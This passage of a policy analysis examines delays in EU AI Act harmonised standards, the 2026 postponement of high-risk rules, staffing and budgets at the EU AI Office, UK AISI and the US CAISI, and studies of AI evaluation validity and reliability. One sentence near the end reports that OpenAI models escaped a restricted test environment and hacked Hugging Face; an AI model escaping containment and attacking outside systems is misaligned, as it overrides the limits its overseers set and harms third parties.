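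EN 18286 went from public enquiry to publication in the Official Journal in 12 months. At the same pace, the drafts on risk management and logging would be published around May 2027, seven months before the first high-risk rules apply in December 2027. A draft that enters enquiry in December 2026 would be published just as those rules start, leaving companies no time to adapt. One case is a weak basis for a forecast. Later standards could move faster because the Commission has now done one review, or slower because tests of accuracy and robustness are harder to agree on than management procedures.

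### The shortcuts of October 2025

CEN and CENELEC had already tried to speed up the work. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* reports that their technical boards met on 14–16 October 2025 and adopted an exceptional package of measures, meant to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small drafting group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote.

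The drawback is that everyone outside the small group would lose influence. The working groups, which normally write the text, would receive these six drafts only "for information and final comments". If the bodies skipped the vote, they would also leave comments from the public enquiry for the next version. A consumer group that found a gap in a draft might therefore see companies rely on the flawed version for years, unless the Commission refused to reference it.

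The dispute went beyond this package. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes heated debates among the committee's experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. Smith sees in them a tension between meeting the deadline and producing sound standards with broad support. CEN and CENELEC responded to such concerns by saying that they had consulted the organisations representing small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests, that every draft would still go through an open enquiry, and that the measures were temporary.

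The package has not met its target for most of the ten areas. It can have done little to speed up EN 18286, because that draft was ready for its enquiry in the same month as the package. The drafts on risk management and logging followed seven months later, but it is unknown how long they would have taken under the old rules.

### The postponement

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems. For stand-alone uses, such as hiring software, the start date moved by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts, it moved by 12 months, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

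Sources give different dates for the EU's adoption of this regulation, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's research service gives 29 May 2026. According to the Official Journal, which is authoritative, Parliament took its position on 16 June, the Council made its decision on 29 June and the regulation is dated 8 July. It appeared in the Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

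Its preamble gives two main reasons for the delay. The first is that the standards, the guidance that might have replaced them, and the national authorities that would supervise the rules were all late. The second is that starting on time would have raised companies' costs too much. The preamble says much less about whether people would face more risk in the meantime, beyond a general promise to maintain the level of protection.

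Companies had made a similar complaint about time. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) reports on 23 interviews, mostly with companies that would have to apply the standards. Interviewees expected the texts only months before the rules took effect, but many thought they would need about a year to put a standard into practice. Smaller firms also struggled to spare staff for the committees, so they had less influence on the content. These are the views of firms with an interest in later deadlines, and 23 interviews cannot show how common the problems are. But the complaint about time was accurate, because on the original timetable companies would have had EN 18286 for less than a month before the rules took effect, and the standard would not yet have had legal force.

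### A real shortage and a convenient one

Some companies wanted a pause regardless of progress on the standards. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, published an open letter asking for a two-year halt. The request also covered the rules for general-purpose models, for which nobody had requested standards. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Commission published its package of changes on 19 November 2025.

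Compliance was possible without standards. In April 2025 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told Kroet that standards "are not mandatory" and that providers could develop high-risk systems without them. Under the Act, most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own products whether or not a standard exists. The main exception is biometric systems, such as face recognition, which a notified body must assess if there is no standard to follow.

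Article 41 of the Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" as a substitute, which give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning any, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It said it valued the knowledge and consensus that the standards process brings together. That is a respectable reason, but the lack of an official text was still partly the Commission's choice.

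The EU's rules for general-purpose AI began to apply on schedule in August 2025 without any harmonised standards, because a voluntary code of practice had taken their place. The comparison with the high-risk rules is limited, since the general-purpose rules cover a few large developers who answer to one office in Brussels, while the high-risk rules cover many companies under 27 sets of national authorities.

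The EU's choice of new dates also suggests that a shortage of standards is not the only reason for the delay. The Commission had proposed tying the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the final text replaced this mechanism with fixed dates. The legislators chose the latest ones, so the rules will not start earlier even if the standards are ready sooner. An advantage of fixed dates is that a company can no longer postpone the law by slowing down a committee on which its own staff sit.

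Critics opposed the package for opposite reasons. More than a hundred civil-society groups and trade unions opposed the Commission's wider digital package as a rollback of people's rights. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. Both sets of critics treat the delay as a political decision but disagree about what it should have been.

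On balance, the missing standards contributed to the postponement and made the original date hard to defend, but they probably did not force the delay by themselves. If all ten had arrived in August 2025, many national authorities would still have been late and companies would still have been asking for a pause. If the Commission had been determined to start on time, it could have begun writing common specifications in 2025, when it already knew that the standards would be late. The legislation also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, so it does not suggest a general loss of interest in regulating AI.

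### Why drafting takes so long

One explanation is that too few people have time to do the work. The committee does not pay its experts, so an employer or a grant has to. The European Commission funds some of them through its StandICT programme, which has given more than €7 million to over 900 experts across digital technology, or less than €8,000 each on average. The EU also gives the four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment a total of about €4.2 million a year for standards work of every kind. Long projects are a heavier burden for such groups than for a company that can keep an engineer on a committee for three years. Smith also lists the standards organisations' limited resources among the causes of delay.

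More money would probably help with drafting, but it would do less about the number of people who have to agree. Smith calls JTC 21 the largest and most inclusive committee structure anyone in European standards has witnessed, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries. Each new participant may catch a mistake but can also object.

The subject's novelty is a separate problem. Smith points out that the EU is asking for standards in areas with no established state of the art. Engineers had decades of practice to draw on when they wrote the boiler code, but nobody has comparable experience of testing whether human oversight of an AI system works. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it mainly criticised the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. At least the criticisms of fit, structure and scope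 concern coordination rather than science.

The committee could not rely on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation that the global standards bodies ISO and IEC published in 2023. The Commission ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 because its aims and its concept of "risk" differed from the Act's. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), produced for the committee's inclusiveness group, reports that JTC 21 also declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC. This kept the content under European control but meant writing more of it from scratch.

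Commercial conflict can slow a committee even when its members know what to do. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) examines the Internet Engineering Task Force, a volunteer body that writes many of the internet's technical rules. Its work slowed between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became a business. Simcoe measured the commercial interest in each proposal by how many participants came from companies rather than universities and other non-profits. He then compared proposals meant to become standards with documents that did not need the same agreement. More commercial participation went with longer delays for the proposed standards, but not in the same way for the other documents. If harder technology had been the whole explanation, both kinds should have slowed. Simcoe concluded that disputes over who would gain from a standard accounted for much of the delay.

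The main conflict over AI standards in JTC 21 seems to be how strict they should be, whereas internet companies argued over whose technology everyone would adopt. That dispute could still prolong negotiations in the same way. A vague requirement on data quality costs a developer less to meet than a precise one, so both sides have a reason to keep arguing over wording that disinterested engineers would settle quickly. Nobody has tested this against the committee's records, which are largely confidential.

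### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, believes that industry dominates the committee. *Bias Baked In* (2025), its report, found that about 55% of the members it examined came from companies or consultancies. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of respondents. Both figures could be right, because people choose whether to answer a questionnaire and an "independent" expert may be a consultant with corporate clients. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, so outsiders cannot determine how much of the membership comes from industry.

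In July 2025 the group complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry that September. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients and open the committee's minutes. EU courts have ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and the group argued that the writing of law should be public. The Commission answered that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal refers to it, and that releasing working documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It added that writing standards requires technical people from industry, who will also be the main users.

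The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports the outcome, dated 25 November, in which Anjinho found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission takes concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of their work and is trying to involve more civil-society groups. She also stressed that procedures for writing such important measures should be transparent, and suggested how the Commission could encourage this.

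The inquiry was about fairness rather than speed, and its finding does not show that companies lack influence, but it does make it less likely that they simply control the committee. If they did and wanted standards, the drafts should have come quickly, and if they wanted none, the Commission's officials were well placed to notice the obstruction. The record fits a divided committee better. The only standard so far came from the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, whose convenor is from the small-business organisation.

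### ISO, IEC and China

The global bodies are not clearly faster. ISO's rules normally allow 18, 24 or 36 months for a project. Its joint AI committee with IEC was set up in 2017 but didn't publish its basic terminology standard until July 2022. ISO/IEC 42001 followed in December 2023. ISO and IEC also have an easier task, because their standards don't have to match the articles of a particular law, and governments can ignore a standard they find too general.

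China moved much faster at first. The Cyberspace Administration and other ministries issued interim rules for generative AI services in July 2023. In October the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published draft security requirements and allowed two weeks for comments, compared with Europe's usual twelve. It published the final document, TC260-003, in February 2024, about seven months after the rules.

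It is far more concrete than anything in EN 18286. A provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, from political content to discrimination and trade secrets. It then draws at least 1,000 of them to test the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Separate tests check that the model refuses the questions it should and does not refuse harmless ones too often. An official can check these numbers quickly, although a provider that writes its own questions may choose easy ones.

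TC260-003 was a technical document, which needs fewer steps than a national standard. The national standard, GB/T 45654, appeared in April 2025 and took effect that November, 28 months after the interim rules. Europe took 27 months from the publication of the AI Act to the first reference to a standard in the Official Journal. China's formal process therefore took about as long as Europe's, and its advantage came from using TC260-003 as a stopgap.

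Other differences also helped China move faster. The ministries that wrote the Chinese rules largely controlled what the test would contain, and opponents had few ways to delay it. Chinese censors had long judged whether texts break content rules, while Europe's committee has to specify properties such as robustness that researchers still argue over. The Chinese document covers one kind of service, whereas Europe's ten areas apply to anything from exam marking to border control.

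Common specifications are a legal route to a similar stopgap in Europe, though Europe could not copy the political arrangements and few Europeans would want to. By February 2025 the Commission had about a dozen officials who had reviewed every draft. They could have turned the most settled parts into a provisional text, then replaced it when the standards arrived. The text would have been incomplete and partly wrong, but it would have given companies something to work from before August 2026.

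## Staff and budget records, audits and interviews at AI regulators

Even a provisional standard needs officials who can apply it. For general-purpose models on the EU market, those officials work at the AI Office. UK AISI and the American CAISI test similar models but have no enforcement powers. Critics describe the AI Office and CAISI as badly understaffed, but the published figures for the three bodies are hard to compare because they measure different things.

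| Body | Staff | Technical staff | Money | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Over 140 (June 2026), of whom about 71 supervise companies | Most of the 40 or so in its safety unit | €46.5 million (2025 comparison) | Enforces the rules for general-purpose models, supports national authorities, promotes AI research and use |
| UK AISI | About 250 (August 2025) | Over 100 | £66 million a year; £240 million over a spending review | Tests models, does and funds research, advises ministers |
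| CAISSI | Enough money for roughly 30 to 43 people (estimate) | Included in that estimate | $10–11 million for 2026, plus part of a one-off loan | Tests models by agreement, helps write voluntary standards |

### Who the EU's 140 people are

The figure of 140 comes from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. When a member of the European Parliament asked her whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models, she replied that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). As a politician answering that question, she had a reason to give the largest accurate number.

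About half of these people do not supervise companies. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, several of which work on subjects such as robotics, health and the use of AI for social purposes. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported in July 2026 that the units for regulation and compliance and for AI safety together had 71 people. In the same month, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people, fewer than Virkkunen's figure. A few people may have left, or the two sources may count temporary staff differently.

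The European AI Office took about two years to reach the size the Commission had promised. In May 2024 the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that it would have more than 140 staff when it opened that June. An opinion piece in the European Business Review put the number at about 85 in early 2025, with only about 30 working on the AI Act. Data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* reported that the total had passed 100 by the office's first anniversary. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it was over 125 by September 2025 and that the Commission planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year. Those hires would have brought the total to at least 160, but Virkkunen's figure about nine months later was "more than 140".

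The part of the office that enforces the Act has grown faster, from about 30 people to 71 in a year and a half. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027, which would bring the total to 111 if nobody leaves. The 2026 amendments expanded the office's duties to include supervising AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines.

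Several people have proposed a much larger team. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole, according to *Regulating AI Agents*. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the two enforcement units. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. All of them want stronger enforcement, and their round numbers look more like targets than calculations of workload. The Commission's Digital Services Act team has 270 people, which shows that the Commission can assemble a larger group when it regards a law as a priority.

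Whether 40 people in a safety unit are too few depends mostly on what the office wants them to do. At 48 person-weeks per model, the figure assumed in the four-limits example, they could check about 36 releases a year. Officials who mainly read the evaluation reports that developers submit would need far less time than officials who repeat the tests themselves, and the Act allows both approaches.

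In June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Christoph notes that the office can appoint panel members to evaluate a model. The panel adds expertise that a headcount leaves out, but because its members are advisers, it is not equivalent to 60 extra inspectors.

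### Comparing British and American budgets

The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. Transformer counted about 250 employees in August 2025, around 90 of them technical. More than half the staff worked in policy, operations and other roles, so comparing Britain's 250 with the 40 in the EU's safety unit would exaggerate the difference. Some of the institute's money goes to research grants, which it awards from a pot of more than £15 million.

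Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the British government allotted the institute £240 million in its 2025 review, as part of a plan for AI. Over three years that would be £80 million a year, not £66 million, but the total may cover a longer period or include equipment, so an annual figure could be misleading. The institute also has priority access to public supercomputers worth over £1.5 billion, which it could not have bought from its own budget. By contrast, *Regulating AI Agents* found no clear guidance on how the AI Office will get the computing power it needs.

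CAISSI's budget is much smaller, though published comparisons differ on by how much. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, while a NIST budget presentation lists its funding before any 2027 increase as $11.0 million. It also received a $10 million loan, spread over 2025 and 2026, from a federal fund for modernising technology. Some comparisons add half of that loan, for a total of $15 million. At $1.35 to the pound, Britain's £66 million is about $89 million, which is nearly nine times CAISSI's appropriation but about six times the total with the loan. The higher ratio is the better guide to lasting capacity, because the loan was a one-off and had a narrower purpose than CAISSI's present work.

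The gap would be even larger relative to the size of the two governments. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the total government budget. This share is a poor measure of need, though, because testing a given model does not cost more in a bigger country.

### What a fully equipped CAISSI would cost

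IFP has also estimated that the work the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives to CAISSI would cost $26 million a year for a minimal version and $84 million for one that could do all of it. IFP is campaigning for more funding for the centre, so its method deserves scrutiny.

IFP based its estimate of the cost per employee on the salary at the highest step of GS-15, the top ordinary grade of federal pay, which was $195,200 in Washington in 2025. It multiplied that salary by 1.8, roughly NIST's ratio of internal operating costs to salaries, to get about $350,000 a year. It used this figure for every employee, although senior engineers cost more and office staff less, and then estimated how many people each group of tasks would need.

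| Part of the $84 million estimate | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million |
| Support staff, overheads, contracts and computing | About $32 million |

IFP adds 10% to the payroll for other overheads, then adds 10% of that subtotal for contracts and grants and 8% of it for computing. A total of $84 million therefore implies a payroll of about $65 million, or some 185 people, plus $6.5 million for overheads, $7 million for contracts and grants and a little under $6 million for computing.

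Some of IFP's estimate looks generous. IFP assumes one support employee for every six to ten technical ones, but at that ratio the four groups of tasks would total only $74–79 million, so the estimate may include other items or some slack. The multiplier of 1.8 already covers running costs, so the extra 10% may count part of them twice. IFP's larger version also looks high in a rough comparison with Britain, at about $454,000 per person against about $356,000, including grants, when Britain's £66 million is divided among 250 people.

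The computing allowance is harder to judge. The $5.7 million would pay for more than 30,000 runs at $168 each, the median model usage cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on the Zero Energy range. But specialists spent five months building that range, so for tests of this kind, expert time is likely to run out long before the computing budget. IFP argues that the staff who build tests could move on to running them, because a finished test can stay useful for many years. That seems optimistic, since two models beat Zero Energy the first time the institute tested them on it.

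By the same percentages, the $26 million version would employ about 57 people. They could run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models, draft baseline standards and meet with industry twice a year. They would have little time for foreign partners and none for many secondary tasks, such as adding AI incidents to industry standards for incident response.

The administration has asked Congress for about that much. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows a request to raise CAISSI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in 2027, while IFP puts the request at $27 million. Either amount would cover the minimal version, or about a third of the full one. IFP notes that officials prepared the request before Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a jump in cyberattack ability. Congress was still working on the 2027 budget when Gates and Szakal presented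 their figures in June.

Raising CAISSI's budget from $11 million to $84 million would take about 9% of what NIST's laboratories received in 2026, and IFP says that NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over how to divide that money. The same request would cut total laboratory funding by 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, so other programmes would lose even more. CAISSI's size in 2026 therefore seems to reflect priorities more than any limit on what the United States can pay. Even with the money, CAISSI would probably not find enough qualified applicants to hire 185 people at once.

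### Jobs lost at NIST

NIST, which houses CAISI, lost more than 700 positions after January 2025 through resignations and other voluntary departures that the administration encouraged, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). Its Information Technology Laboratory, which writes standards and runs tests, lost about 89 people in one year, nearly a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left.

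One programme at the laboratory shows that neither headcount nor backlog alone is a reliable measure of the effect of such losses. NIST checks the encryption in products that federal agencies buy, which involves reading hundreds of pages of documents for each product. The last 30 checks took 348 days on average. The backlog nevertheless fell from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months in early 2026. David Hawes, who manages the programme, said this happened "in spite of the loss" and that the queue would be much shorter if those people had stayed. He is probably right, since the remaining work was labour-intensive.

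CAISI has also had problems that a bigger budget would not fix, including unstable leadership. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) called CAISI "tiny" and reported that it still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. By then its staff were also reporting informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

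### Why hiring is slow

Pay is the most obvious difficulty. *Regulating AI Agents* compared base salaries in dollars for senior technical roles and for legal ones.

| Employer | Senior technical roles | Legal roles |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AISI | $126,000–175,000 | $58,000–101,000 |
| Large AI companies' European offices | $241,000–422,000, some above $724,000 | About $199,000–290,000 |

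For technical roles, the bottom of the British range is higher than the top of the EU range. The company figures leave out shares, which can be worth more than the salary. Gross pay understates what AI Office staff receive relative to others, because they pay an EU tax that is usually lighter than national income tax, and some get allowances for living abroad or for their families. For lawyers, the two public bodies pay about the same, so the AI Office is at no obvious disadvantage in hiring them.

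Matching UK AISI's technical pay would not cost the EU much. The midpoint of the AI Office's technical pay range is about $70,000 below UK AISI's. Paying that difference to 40 people would cost $2.8 million a year, or about 5% of the office's $55 million budget, as reported by Transformer. The obstacle is the Commission's pay scales, which apply to all its departments and leave little room for exceptions. Britain made exceptions for UK AISI, whose chair, Ian Hogarth, attributes some of the institute's speed to freedom from ordinary civil-service procedures.

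Eligibility rules shrink the pool of candidates further. The European Commission's July 2026 call for staff, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), is open only to EU citizens, who must know two EU languages and pass a standard entry test. UK AISI, by contrast, advertises that it can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles.

Member states also expect their citizens to be represented. In another advertisement, for a legal officer, the European Commission (2026) encourages applications from citizens of 14 countries that are under-represented on its staff, including Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands. It reserves no posts for them and promises to choose on merit. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that any balancing by nationality is more likely to be an implicit political wish than a fixed rule.

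Recruitment takes months. The European Commission opened its first call for technology specialists in March 2024, and its *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) still described that recruitment as under way in December. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. Applications to become the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty in September 2025. By July 2026 Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, had been appointed chief scientific adviser, apparently the same post.

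The July 2026 call will not produce experienced staff soon either. It closed on 8 September and was for about 40 posts during 2027, which the Commission may postpone or cancel if the budget falls short. The posts are for lawyers, paralegals, operations staff and technical staff, with ten technical specialisms ranging from chips and data centres to attacks on models. A technical specialist who applied in September and started in January 2027 would finish a nine-month probation that autumn, more than a year after applying.

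Contracts under this call last one year at first and six at most. A specialist the office hired on those terms in 2027 would have to leave or find another type of post by 2033, perhaps just as they were becoming good at the job. These terms may deter candidates who can find permanent work elsewhere. They also limit how much an agency can gain from experience, which the FDA's reviewers and the steamboat inspectors had time to build up.

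Departures seem a smaller problem than recruitment so far. Transformer used public LinkedIn profiles to find at least two people who had left the AI Office for UK AISI in 2025. That is few for an office of 125, though the profiles miss some moves. The office had also hired Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI and Simon Möller from Google, so pay does not decide every case. The chance to write or enforce the first large AI law may attract people whom the salary would not.

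Better rules could ease the shortage of experts but not end it. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent was very small, and that many went to the United States or preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. Public bodies compete for experts with one another as well as with companies. If the EU matched British pay, some of its new staff would probably come from London, so the number of people able to test models for governments would grow by less than the AI Office did.

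### National authorities and notified bodies

National authorities will enforce most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Every member state had to name its authorities by August 2025. That September, EDRi's *Open Letter* (2025), from a network of digital-rights groups and its allies, complained that almost no state had done so. The groups wanted faster enforcement, but the EU's legislators also gave this delay as one reason for postponing the rules.

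Staffing an authority is also much harder than naming one. In 2026, states were still deciding how large their authorities would be, according to *Regulating AI Agents*. Germany's draft law of September 2025 proposed 100 full-time posts for its national body. These staff would also run a help desk for firms and a regulatory sandbox, where companies test AI systems under supervision, so fewer than 100 would carry out inspections. If many of the 27 states try to hire at once, they will compete with each other and the AI Office for the same small group of specialists.

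Delays at the national level also hold up the approval of notified bodies. Under Article 28 of the Act, each state names an authority to assess and approve them, and testing companies cannot be approved until that authority exists. The standard for conformity assessment is still in draft, so applicants also lack a settled description of the work.

The shortage of outside assessors may matter less than it did for medical devices, because they will mainly be needed for biometric systems and AI inside regulated products. But assessing AI in a lift requires a body that understands both lifts and machine learning. The organisations approved for medical devices could not simply take on this work, because they already have backlogs. With the product rules postponed to August 2028, governments have time to approve more assessors if they begin the process.

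### Audits and interviews inside agencies

Outsiders have occasionally checked whether agencies carried out their AI duties. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) looked for public evidence that the US government had met each of 45 legal requirements in the AI in Government Act and two executive orders from 2019 and 2020. They could verify fewer than 40%. They also examined up to 220 agencies and found that nearly half had failed to publish the required list of their AI uses, including some agencies that demonstrably used machine learning.

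The researchers concluded that the government lacked the capacity to carry out its own AI policies. Their method supports a narrower claim, because they counted only what agencies made public, and an agency may do the work without publishing it. Low priority at the top may also explain some of the missing lists, since an agency does not need a machine-learning expert to ask its departments which systems they use. It needs an official with time and a superior who wants the answer. An audit of documents cannot show whether a list is missing because of lack of skill or low priority.

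For *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022), a report from the Alan Turing Institute, Aitken, Leslie and colleagues interviewed staff at British regulators of different sizes and remits. The regulators' readiness for AI varied widely, and staff described gaps in knowledge, limited resources and difficulty coordinating with other regulators. The report proposed a shared hub where regulators could pool expertise instead of each building its own team. Staff know which posts stay empty, but they may have reason to overstate shortages because a report on capacity could bring their agency more money.

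Both studies describe governments before ChatGPT, or just after it, and contain little about the AI Office or CAISSI. *AI and the public administration* (IGAS, 2026), a more recent audit by three French government inspectorates, covers the administration's own use of AI, not the regulation of AI companies. It found that each administration was experimenting within its own budget and skills, with no real pooling. Several ministries had built separate general-purpose assistants for tasks such as summarising and translating. The British report had found a similar lack of coordination four years earlier. Central teams would be a cheap way to ease part of the shortage in both countries, and they are missing more because of how governments organise themselves than because of the number of experts available.

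The best recent interviews about enforcement come from journalists. Satariano and Kang of the *New York Times* spoke to more than 20 people for a September 2026 article. Uuk (2026) summarises it in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. They found that staffing and budget limits had hampered enforcement of the AI Act and that technical know-how was still being built up. They also found that the Commission's leaders were undecided about regulating more strictly because they feared the economic and geopolitical consequences. Such interviews reveal motives that do not appear in a staffing table, but the journalists chose whom to interview, and Uuk works for a group that has argued for more staff at the AI Office.

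### What a headcount leaves out

Staff counts don't measure what employees achieve. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Critics had called the office too small, yet it used its mildest power almost at once. Writing questions is much less work than judging the answers, though, and carrying out a model evaluation that the developer disputes is harder still. Useful measures would be the time the office takes to close a case and the share of new models it examines, much as economists measured months per application at the FDA.

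Nearly everyone who publishes a staff count for an AI regulator has an interest in the figure. Agencies that want a larger budget and campaigners who want stricter rules benefit from a low count, while ministers facing hostile questions benefit from a high one. The figures for the AI Office fit this pattern. The Commission gave a figure of 140 when a member of parliament doubted the office's capacity, and the figure of 36 appeared in a headline about how few people would use its new powers. The numbers can still be accurate. Kevin Stine, who directs NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, is an exception because he described the laboratory's losses without asking for more staff or money.

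Claims of shortage are more believable when they are backed by evidence that the agency could not easily shape. Records that the Commission produced for other purposes show the pay scales, the posts that stayed empty and the nine months that the first call for specialists took. They support the view that the AI Office wanted more people than it could hire in 2024 and 2025. They are weaker evidence about 2027, when the number of posts will depend on a budget that politicians have yet to agree.

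More staff would not close every gap in enforcement. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The *New York Times* reported that the incident fell into a legal grey area because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. With 200 inspectors, the AI Office could have investigated faster if it had jurisdiction, but only the EU's legislators or courts could settle whether it did.

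## Experiments on how well AI evaluations measure risk

Even with clear jurisdiction and 200 inspectors, the AI Office would need tests whose results it could defend in court. A police breath test illustrates four requirements for such tests. Its reading has to track how drunk a driver is (validity), and a second machine has to give nearly the same reading (reliability). The test also has to account for effort, so the machine rejects short, weak breaths, which give readings that are too low. Finally, the law has to tie a decision to a particular reading, which in England is 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath. Since 2024, researchers have run experiments on AI evaluations that bear on each of these requirements.

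### Whether a test measures the risk

Most public tests of language models are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that produce a score. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks. They filtered 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-technology conferences by keyword and with a language model's help. Then 29 experts assessed the remaining papers against 21 questions.

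About 78% of the papers defined the ability they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were not generally agreed on. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or gave a margin of uncertainty when comparing scores. Evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability appeared in 53% of the papers.

The review gives a maths example of how a score can mislead. Some benchmarks reuse questions from an exam that students sit without a calculator, so the examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on these questions and still fail with larger numbers. The review also found that tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend, often try to measure contested ideas such as "harmlessness". If a statute used that word, the regulator would have to define it before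 any test of it could be valid.

Two reviewers who assessed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review covers academic papers from 2018 to 2024, few of which were written with legal decisions in mind. It is good evidence that a regulator should not adopt an existing benchmark as it is, but weaker evidence about tests that governments build themselves.

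A regulator can partly check whether an evaluation is valid without waiting for harm to happen. Tests of the same ability should rank models similarly, and tests of unrelated abilities should not. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this check to 56 benchmarks.

Government cyber ranges come closer to measuring the risk that worries legislators, because a model has to break into a network instead of answering questions about how to do it. But most ranges leave out part of a real attack. According to AppSec Adventures' blog summary, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the ranges that UK AISI used that spring had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute's parent ministry and the NCSC acknowledged in *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) that evaluation in synthetic environments gives only a limited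 understanding of real-world use.

### Whether a second laboratory gets the same result

The best evidence on reliability comes from joint testing by members of the international network of AI safety institutes. In autumn 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the results.

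On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, Singapore measured 89.9% and the United States 96.4%, although both had put the same eight worked examples in the prompt. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to how their software picked the answer out of the model's text and how much text they let the model write. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Britain's was 94.8%, so all three scores were within 1.6 points of each other.

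Debugging could not remove the differences between the teams' scores on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer, because the teams had deliberately given the model different instructions. The British and Singaporean teams used basic instructions, and the model scored 73.3 and 77.5 out of 100, respectively. The American team told it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining the instructions, and it scored 82.7. If a rule had set the pass mark at 80, the model would have passed only the American team's test.

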